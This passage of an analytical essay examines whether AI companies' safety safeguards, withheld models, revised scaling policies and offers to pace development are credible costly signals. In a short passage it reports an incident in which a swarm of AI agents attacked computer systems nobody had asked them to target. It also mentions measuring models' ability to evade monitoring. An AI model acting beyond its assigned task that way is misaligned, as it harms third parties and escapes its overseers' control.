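| Limits on outbound data | Yes, by setting them loosely | No | Partly, to protect the weights |

Wrongly refused requests are the drawback of heightened safeguards that outsiders can see most easily and that a company has least reason to want. But they show only that a filter exists. A filter that blocked every question containing the word "virus" would refuse legitimate questions from many biologists, and a determined attacker could get around it by using different words.

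The security controls may work very well, but showing outsiders how they work could help an attacker. CSET mentions this tension between openness and security as a general difficulty with costly signals.

Part of what Anthropic spent on ASL-3 was a reducible cost. The company started building the protections before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them, because it expected models in the near future to need them and wanted practice. Most of this early spending would be wasted only if Anthropic later abandoned the safeguards or its forecast turned out to be wrong.

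In February 2026 Anthropic said it had been able to put ASL-3 in place alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It said this in a post explaining why it was changing its policy before it reached higher danger levels, where it thought some safeguards might be impossible without help from governments or other companies. It therefore had a reason to stress how manageable ASL-3 had been by comparison. But the claim is plausible, because some other developers have also adopted classifiers against biological weapons, which they would be less likely to do if the cost were prohibitive.

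If ASL-3 was affordable, adopting it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up for safety. The adoption can still be good evidence that the protections exist, provided someone would catch a company that faked them.

### Holding a model back

A company that withholds a model loses sales, which seems like a more serious sacrifice. In its case study of language models, CSET compares Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot Claude with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described the model's risks and the company's precautions. CSET considers the delay the more convincing signal because Anthropic gave up possible revenue, whereas OpenAI published its warnings alongside a product it was launching.

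That reading is open to several objections. Outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of when Claude was ready and why the company waited. Nobody knows how much Anthropic, then a young company, would have earned in those months. CSET also defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down, but Anthropic could no longer back down from a delay that had already ended. The system card also carried a risk for OpenAI, because it recorded weaknesses that critics, courts and regulators could later use against the company.

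There is more evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general sale in April 2026. About two months later, on 9 June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with new guardrails (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). In Emily Chang's interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially. The published summary of the interview gives no figure for that loss but puts the cost of cutting off customers in China at several hundred million dollars.

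Counting all the sales that Anthropic missed would overstate its loss. Some customers who couldn't buy Mythos presumably bought older Anthropic models, which may have been cheaper to run. Suppose, with invented figures, that Mythos would have brought in $100 million over the two months. The same customers instead spent $60 million on older models, which cost $30 million less to run than Mythos would have. Withholding Mythos then cost Anthropic $10 million.

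The $100 million of free usage that Anthropic offered its partners needs a similar adjustment, because providing it may have cost Anthropic much less. At the listed price for the model's output, $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens, but Anthropic gave up only the computing power needed to produce them. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners, and Chang named all four among the company's biggest backers. Giving free usage to major backers and future customers can be good business, so a company with no worries about safety might have offered it too.

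Anthropic may instead have restricted Mythos because it didn't have enough computers to offer it to everyone. If so, the restriction may have cost the company almost nothing, because any chips used to run Mythos would have had to be taken from products that customers were already paying for.

Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from Anthropic and predates the restriction. The model became public knowledge in March through a data leak. Victoria's article on Anthropic's server problems quotes a leaked draft in which the company called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and said it wanted to make the model much more efficient "before any general release". In the week of the leak, Anthropic also cut back its service at peak hours because demand was straining its servers. Amodei's figures also suggest a shortage. He told Chang that Anthropic had planned for computing to grow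 tenfold in a year, but that revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, revenue would grow about eightyfold in a year.

Competitors soon used the issue. Two days after the Mythos announcement, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported on a note OpenAI had sent to some investors. According to Quartz (2026), the note portrayed Anthropic as short of computing power and estimated its 2025 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, against 1.9 for OpenAI. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying this, and a shortage wouldn't prove that Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of it. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that by 7 May sceptics were claiming that a shortage was the reason. Anthropic replied that its motive was purely safety.

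Both explanations may be partly right. A company that was only short of computers could have sold Mythos to anyone at a very high price, which would have limited demand and brought in money. Anthropic already had a price list for its partners, so the shortage alone doesn't explain why it kept other customers out. The June release is consistent with both explanations, because it came with new guardrails, but Anthropic might also have made the model cheaper to run in the intervening two months. To work out what Anthropic gave up, outsiders would need to know its spare capacity in April and what Mythos cost to run then.

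An opportunistic company would lose as many sales as a sincere one by withholding an equally profitable model. But a company would lose much less if its model were unfinished, unprofitable or less capable than advertised. Withholding is therefore a poor way to tell sincere companies from opportunistic ones unless outsiders have independent evidence of what the model would have earned.

### Giving up some of a model's abilities

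A company can sell a version of a model that is worse at dangerous tasks instead of withholding the model. Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fortune reported that about 95 per cent of sessions involved no such switch, though there were complaints that the safeguards blocked too much.

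The same system redirects some requests connected with distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. This helps stop competitors from copying Anthropic's work, so even a company that didn't care about public safety would have a reason to do it. Anthropic also reduced the cost of the other restrictions by giving a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers a version called Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. These groups are among the customers who would miss the restricted abilities most.

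Weakening the model itself, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, is harder to reverse than redirecting requests. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30 per cent on a hacking test, and its new model would score 90 per cent without this removal and 80 per cent with it. The weakened model would still keep five-sixths of the improvement.

A developer that lets people download its model's weights has the most reason to leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. It can't rely on filters as Anthropic does, because anyone running their own copy could remove them. Leaving the material out affects every copy, though someone with enough examples of cyberattacks could restore some of the missing skill by training the model further.

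People who download the model can rerun the hacking test to check the 80 per cent, but they would need a version trained with the removed material to check the 90 per cent. An opportunistic company could therefore exaggerate the earlier score to make its sacrifice look larger. It could also remove only the material that most resembled the test, which would lower the score but leave most of the model's hacking ability intact.

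The lower score also doesn't measure how much business the developer lost. Security firms use the same skills as attackers when they test their clients' systems, and some may choose another model. Customers who want help with spreadsheets won't notice the difference, so a company that sells mostly to them can give up some hacking ability without losing much business.

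## Promises a company can rewrite

An opportunistic company can promise to keep its safeguards for years without giving anything up when it makes the promise. The promise constrains the company only if breaking it would lead to large losses later, which requires an audience that would notice the breach, object to it and be able to impose those losses.

Suppose a company that breaks a promise would lose 40 if its customers left in protest. If there is a 50% chance that anyone notices the breach, and a 50% chance that customers who hear about it care enough to leave, the expected loss is 10. If no rival sells anything as good, customers may stay however much they care, and the expected loss falls to zero.

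### Audience costs

Political scientists call a loss of this kind an audience cost. Fearon set out the theory in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two governments confront each other in public, and at any moment each can attack, back down or hold out a little longer. A leader who backs down suffers politically at home, and the damage grows as the confrontation goes on. Eventually it would be so great that the leader would rather attack than back down.

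The government that would be hurt more by retreating is less likely to retreat, so the other side learns more from its decision to escalate. Fearon suggested that democracies may therefore signal their intentions more clearly, since voters can punish leaders who retreat.

There is little direct historical evidence of audience costs, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making threats they might have to abandon. Michael Tomz therefore ran the survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). In the main one, 1,127 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders back, then did nothing when they carried on. American troops fought in neither version, so any difference in approval was a reaction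 to the empty threat.

About half of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president's conduct, compared with about a third of those who read that he had stayed out all along. The gap was 16 percentage points. It was wider when the president had gone further before backing down, and especially wide among politically active people. Those who disapproved seemed to worry mainly about the country's reputation.

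In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that such costs matter much in real crises. They argue that leaders rarely make unambiguous threats, because they want to keep their options open. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. When voters do punish a retreat, it may be because they think it humiliated the country, and they might have been just as angry if the leader had never made a threat.

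The two findings are compatible. Tomz's participants read a short story in which the breach was unmistakable and the president offered no excuse. Real leaders word their threats loosely and explain why circumstances have changed.

Companies can do the same, and their audiences may be harder to provoke than voters. Survey respondents can express disapproval without giving anything up, but a customer who leaves an AI company in protest loses access to its product, and an employee who resigns loses a salary.

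### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. GovAI quotes a description of the old policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

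Many people took this to mean that Anthropic couldn't back out of its commitments later, even though it could amend the policy itself. One critic says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind the company in this way.

Anthropic had already rewritten its commitments in smaller ways. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard, it narrowed the range of attackers the security standard had to stop. A footnote had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, and the new wording exempted sophisticated insiders in general.

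Anthropic published both changes, and it had a reasonable argument that a tight deadline leads to rushed tests. Still, someone who checked only whether the company met its security standard on 22 May would have missed that the standard had just become easier to meet.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation. GovAI explains that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors had none. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

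Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. If Anthropic stopped to wait for safeguards it might be unable to build alone, less careful developers could take the lead. According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that the old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

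Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with a published list of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress on them. By April it had met two, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Meeting goals like these is evidence of diligence, but it requires giving up far less than a pause would.

Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so outsiders learn nothing from the statement about what Anthropic will do. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised one of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's summaries of these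 revisions don't mention restoring the pause commitment.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it. He says such policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never one of the main aims. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it could not later drop, and that the company was responsible for this.

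Karnofsky's main argument is that keeping the promise could have required Anthropic to stop development, perhaps for years, or do something almost as drastic. Its leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no other way to build the matching safeguards in time. He expected that a pause by Anthropic alone would make it look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

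Karnofsky's critics reply that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the details of its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the promise to pause. Some say that people chose jobs because of that promise. Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, and who relied on it. Critics also point out that Anthropic's leaders have a lot of money at stake, and Karnofsky works for the company.

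GovAI's reviewers were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise on paper that it wouldn't follow. They had already considered a pause unlikely.

The promise was still a weak signal, though Karnofsky may well be right that pausing alone would have been a mistake. The problem of competition was known before 2026. METR's original proposal for these policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023, had already discussed what a careful company should do if others rushed ahead. If Anthropic was going to pause only when a pause seemed wise at the time, outsiders could learn little more from the promise than that Anthropic would use its judgement.

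The visible losses were small. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, but mentions no fine, lost contract or departing investor. Anthropic dropped the promise in the same quarter that its revenue more than tripled. Demand for its models drove that growth. Nobody knows how many customers or recruits Anthropic lost, but any loss of customers was too small to show in its growth.

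The timing probably helped, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before anyone could show that the conditions for a pause had been met. It therefore never reached a point where it was supposed to pause and didn't. Tomz's participants could react to such a failure, while Anthropic's critics had to object to a change in a document.

Karnofsky began pushing inside the company for the new version of the policy in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. That kind of delay might stop a company from dropping a safeguard on impulse, but it wouldn't stop leaders who had already decided to drop it.

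### Promises that depend on rivals

Even before 2026, Anthropic's promise had an exception. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

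OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

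These clauses can greatly reduce how much outsiders can learn from a promise. In the earlier example with a reward of 10, deterring an opportunistic company required a penalty of at least 30 when the chance of exposure was 0.3. Suppose a clause releases the company if any one of the eleven others with safety frameworks lacks equivalent safeguards. If each of them independently has a 90 per cent chance of having such safeguards, the chance that all eleven do is about 31 per cent. The company can face a penalty only in that case, so the penalty needed to deter it rises to about 96.

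The company that wants to be released from its promise also decides whether its rivals' safeguards are equivalent. Karnofsky himself says it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. An opportunistic company can use that uncertainty as an excuse, and outsiders will struggle to prove it wrong.

A promise with no exceptions may be worth even less, though, if nobody expects the company to keep it when a rival pulls ahead. An exception can also let a sincere company make a promise when it otherwise couldn't. OpenAI's requirement to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is useful because outsiders would know when the company had used its exception and could ask it to name the rival and the missing safeguard. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards without saying so, it would break its promise even if a rival had behaved recklessly.

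### The record on promises to the White House

One company's change of policy can't show how AI companies in general treat their promises. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the sixteen companies had kept these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

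The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. A company got a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the requirement. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

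The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. Average scores varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
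| Testing models for dangerous weaknesses | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues give both figures in the last row, apparently because they counted Palantir as scoring zero in one calculation and 100 per cent in the other. The top score is inflated, since companies that make no audio or images passed most of the questions behind it automatically. The eight that do averaged 84 per cent.

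All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, that group's scores are higher partly because its companies promised things they would have done anyway.

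A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its word. Meta received one for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Each company largely controlled its own score because it chose what to publish.

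There was no penalty for ignoring the commitments, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them, so an audience that wanted to punish a breach would have had trouble detecting one.

### Offers to slow down together

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI made much larger offers. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

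Amodei's only promise that didn't depend on anyone else was that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Limits on the pace of development would require other companies to join, and some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult.

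In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other first steps, which it hoped to formalise over time. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise depends on the company's beliefs rather than on its rivals, so an outsider could hardly ever show that Anthropic had broken it.

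Outside access is easier to check, but also limited. In November, METR published the results of a high-access investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, rather than Anthropic's alone.

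OpenAI made its offer on 30 November, in an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Its two principles, quoted in Downes (2026), *People must remain in control of the future*, are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which they call "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

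A company that had to demonstrate its safeguards could fail, so Downes is too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But somebody has to decide whether the company has failed, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

A company that doesn't want to slow down may still gain by offering to, if it expects its rivals to refuse. Suppose it gains 10 by looking willing, would lose 50 by slowing down, and must honour its offer if the others accept. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, its expected loss is 5, so the offer is worth making even if the company cares nothing for safety. At 30 per cent the expected loss is 15, and only a company that sees some benefit in slowing down would make the offer. Outsiders therefore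 learn more from an offer when rivals are likely to accept it.

Anthropic's reply on 4 December therefore affects how outsiders read OpenAI's offer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said he was eager to work on shared measures, and he published data on Anthropic's own models. OpenAI now has less reason to assume that its largest competitor will refuse.

OpenAI also says it has already paused once. The Rupture Brief reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that in September the company stopped training and evaluating its top models "at a real competitive cost". Because a past pause doesn't depend on what rivals do next, it is better evidence than an offer to pause, if outsiders can confirm how long it lasted and what OpenAI gave up.

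### A yardstick that companies can bend

Companies can't keep to a common limit unless they can measure how close they are to it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, among other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

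Under OpenAI's proposed "common limits" for training, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

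Companies can't compare their figures directly, because each tests its models on its own code and splits text into fragments in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one company splits the page into 1,000 fragments and the other into 1,250, their models' losses per fragment are 0.80 and 0.64, respectively. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic uses more fragments per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

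Kaplan's more basic objection is that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

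He also argues that a company could, with almost no effort, make its loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, it could have the model always assign a tenth of its probability to a meaningless fragment that never appears in real text. The probabilities of all the real fragments would then shrink by a tenth, and the loss would rise by about 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.68 would appear to have a loss of about 0.79, above a limit of 0.70. To use the model, the company would ignore the fragment and get back the original predictions.

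Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, which could keep it within a limit on perplexity. An inspector with access to the model would spot this trick quickly, but subtler ones would be harder to find. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other proposals for slowing development. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe, because it at least involves a definite number.

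### Making the offers binding

A binding version would need a measure that the companies don't control. Outside evaluators could choose the test material, keep it secret and run the test themselves on models taken directly from training. Kaplan wants to track more than the loss, including a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research. Each extra measure would prevent some ways of cheating but give companies more definitions to argue over.

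The evaluators would also need the right to announce a breach without the company's permission. If the company could remove the evidence by calling it confidential, it could at least delay when an audience learned enough to object.

Somebody would then have to impose a loss. Companies could deposit money that they would forfeit if the evaluators found a breach, or sign contracts that let customers leave without a fee. Amodei prefers legislation. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

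Any agreement also needs a rule for changing it, because some of its limits will turn out to be mistaken. A company could promise to wait a year after announcing any weakening of its safeguards before putting the change into effect, unless the outside evaluators agreed to an earlier date. This would let the company correct mistaken limits while preventing it from loosening one on its own just as a model reached it.

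## What silence and vague thresholds tell an outsider

Companies release most models without declaring an escalation, so outsiders have to decide whether the lack of a warning is reassuring. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, outsiders should treat silence as a bad sign.

### When silence is bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted the ones inside. The seller doesn't have to put a number on the label, but any number he gives must be true, because buyers can count the apples later at no cost. If he writes "at least six", the box must contain exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he leaves the label blank,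 buyers should assume that the box is empty.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches a similar conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell that he is hiding something, she assumes it is very unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything.

Suppose customers would pay $90 million for access to a safe AI model, $40 million for a doubtful one and $20 million for a dangerous one, and that the three kinds are equally common. If no company published anything, customers would pay each company the average, $50 million. A company with a safe model could get $90 million by proving that it is safe, so it publishes the proof. The remaining models are worth $30 million on average, so companies with doubtful models publish too, to get $40 million. Customers can then infer that any company still silent has a dangerous model,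 and they pay it $20 million. Economists call this process unravelling.

What an outsider should infer from a company's silence depends on what the company's audience wants. If investors value powerful models and the company could prove that its model had a dangerous ability, investors should take its silence as a sign that the model is weak.

### Why silence is usually harder to read

Unravelling can stop early if publishing the proof is expensive. Suppose it costs $25 million in the example. A company with a safe model still publishes, because it keeps $65 million. A company with a doubtful model would keep only $15 million, so it stays silent alongside the companies with dangerous models. Robert Verrecchia analysed costs of this kind in 1983, and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises his result that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a company will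 disclose it. Verrecchia later found that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then hurts them more. Vague test results are therefore easier to withhold.

Silence is also ambiguous when a company may have nothing to disclose. The better-known theory in Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains why managers withhold information even when publishing it wouldn't affect the firm's earnings. Investors can't be sure that the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

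Suppose there are twelve companies, four each with safe, doubtful and dangerous models. Proof is free again, but only half the companies have tested their models. The two tested companies with safe models publish. The other ten companies have two safe models, four doubtful ones and four dangerous ones, worth an average of $42 million each. A tested company with a doubtful model would get only $40 million by publishing, so it keeps quiet.

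| Situation | Who publishes | What a silent company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Every company has free proof | Companies with safe or doubtful models | $20 million |
| Proof costs $25 million | Companies with safe models | $30 million |
| Only half the companies have proof, which is free | Tested companies with safe models | $42 million |

In the last case, a company with a dangerous model gets more than twice what customers would pay if they knew the truth.

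Unlike Grossman's apple seller, an AI company will find it hard to prove good news about safety. A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous has shown that it can, but one who fails may not have tried the right approach. A company that declares no danger may therefore have a safe model, may not have tested it properly, or may have seen something worrying and decided not to say so.

Even an explicit statement that a model falls below a threshold can rest on incomplete testing. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not reach the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it considered the model no more capable overall than Fable 5. Mahajan objects in *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* that Opus 5 could still be better at biology, and that Anthropic should have run its slower, non-automated tests instead of guessing what they would show.

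### When declaring is expensive

A company also has a reason to keep quiet if a declaration would oblige it to act against its interests. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes this pressure from inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, two of the higher thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI's ability to carry out AI research, would have triggered the commitment to pause. Karnofsky writes that declaring that a model had crossed either one could have been "extremely damaging to the company", with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards would be strong enough.

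He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He was also arguing for removing these duties, which gave him a reason to emphasise the harm they did. But this is awkward for someone in his position to admit, and the theory predicts it.

Heavier duties give a company more reason to delay declaring a danger. Suppose it would lose 60 by failing to declare a real danger, and 15 by taking on the duties that any declaration brings. It will declare when it thinks the chance of danger is above 25 per cent, because 25 per cent of 60 is 15. If the loss from the duties is 45, it will wait until it thinks the chance is above 75 per cent.

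Heavier duties make a declaration more convincing and silence less reassuring. If models are spread evenly across all probabilities of danger, the average chance of danger rises from about 13 to about 38 per cent for an undeclared model, and from about 63 to about 88 per cent for a declared one.

This can happen without anyone lying, because the evidence usually leaves room for judgement. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) points out that a company needs evidence about nearly the whole process of making a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed a biological threshold, but can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one step where the model's ability is missing or uncertain. Suppose the process has five steps, and testers think there is an 80 per cent chance that the model can help enough with each. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can do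 so for all five is only about 33 per cent. Testers could therefore find worrying evidence at every step and still reasonably conclude that the model probably falls short.

### Declaring that a danger can't be ruled out

The ASL-3 declaration of May 2025 went against this tendency, since Anthropic escalated without having found that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company as calling the step "a precautionary and provisional action". According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025), its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard even when it wasn't sure a model needed one. The company had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 and that Opus 4 didn't need anything stronger.

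Outsiders could therefore infer only that the danger lay somewhere in the wide range between a level Anthropic could dismiss and a level that would require still more protection. Karnofsky calls much of this range the "grey zone", where a company can neither make a good case that the risk is low nor convince most people that it is high. More than nine months after the activation, he wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk, despite a well-funded randomised trial. A confirmed threshold crossing would have been much stronger evidence of danger.

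The declaration is better evidence of care. A careless company can use ambiguous results as an excuse to do nothing, and outsiders would have had trouble proving Anthropic wrong if it had done so. Instead, it paid for the filters and accepted the lost goodwill of users whose harmless questions they blocked. But its own policy required it to escalate when it couldn't show that a model was well below a threshold, so doing nothing would have broken a published rule. The safeguards were also manageable. When Anthropic considered the duties attached to higher thresholds too burdensome, it rewrote them. Companies are likely to make precautionary declarations most often when the safeguards they trigger aren't very burdensome.

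Thresholds have also proved less persuasive than Anthropic hoped. It had expected that when a model crossed one, it could present its evidence and urge governments and other companies to act. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that this had mostly not happened, and that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing quick tests doesn't show that a model could help someone through months of laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

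### Mythos 5 and the higher biological threshold

Anthropic faced a similar problem in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. By then its policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons and closely resembles the threshold behind ASL-3. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

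In the system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities but judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the threshold.

The strongest single piece of evidence that a threshold had been crossed came from a beneficial exercise, planning how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had produced plans that were better than those of all three specialist teams in both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that plans like these would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

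This suggests that the model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, but six teams is a very small sample. Anthropic also doesn't describe any teams that worked without the model, so we can't tell from the exercise how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

Anthropic said the model fell short mainly because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and because its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological attack, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, so some uncertainty would have remained however many experts it consulted.

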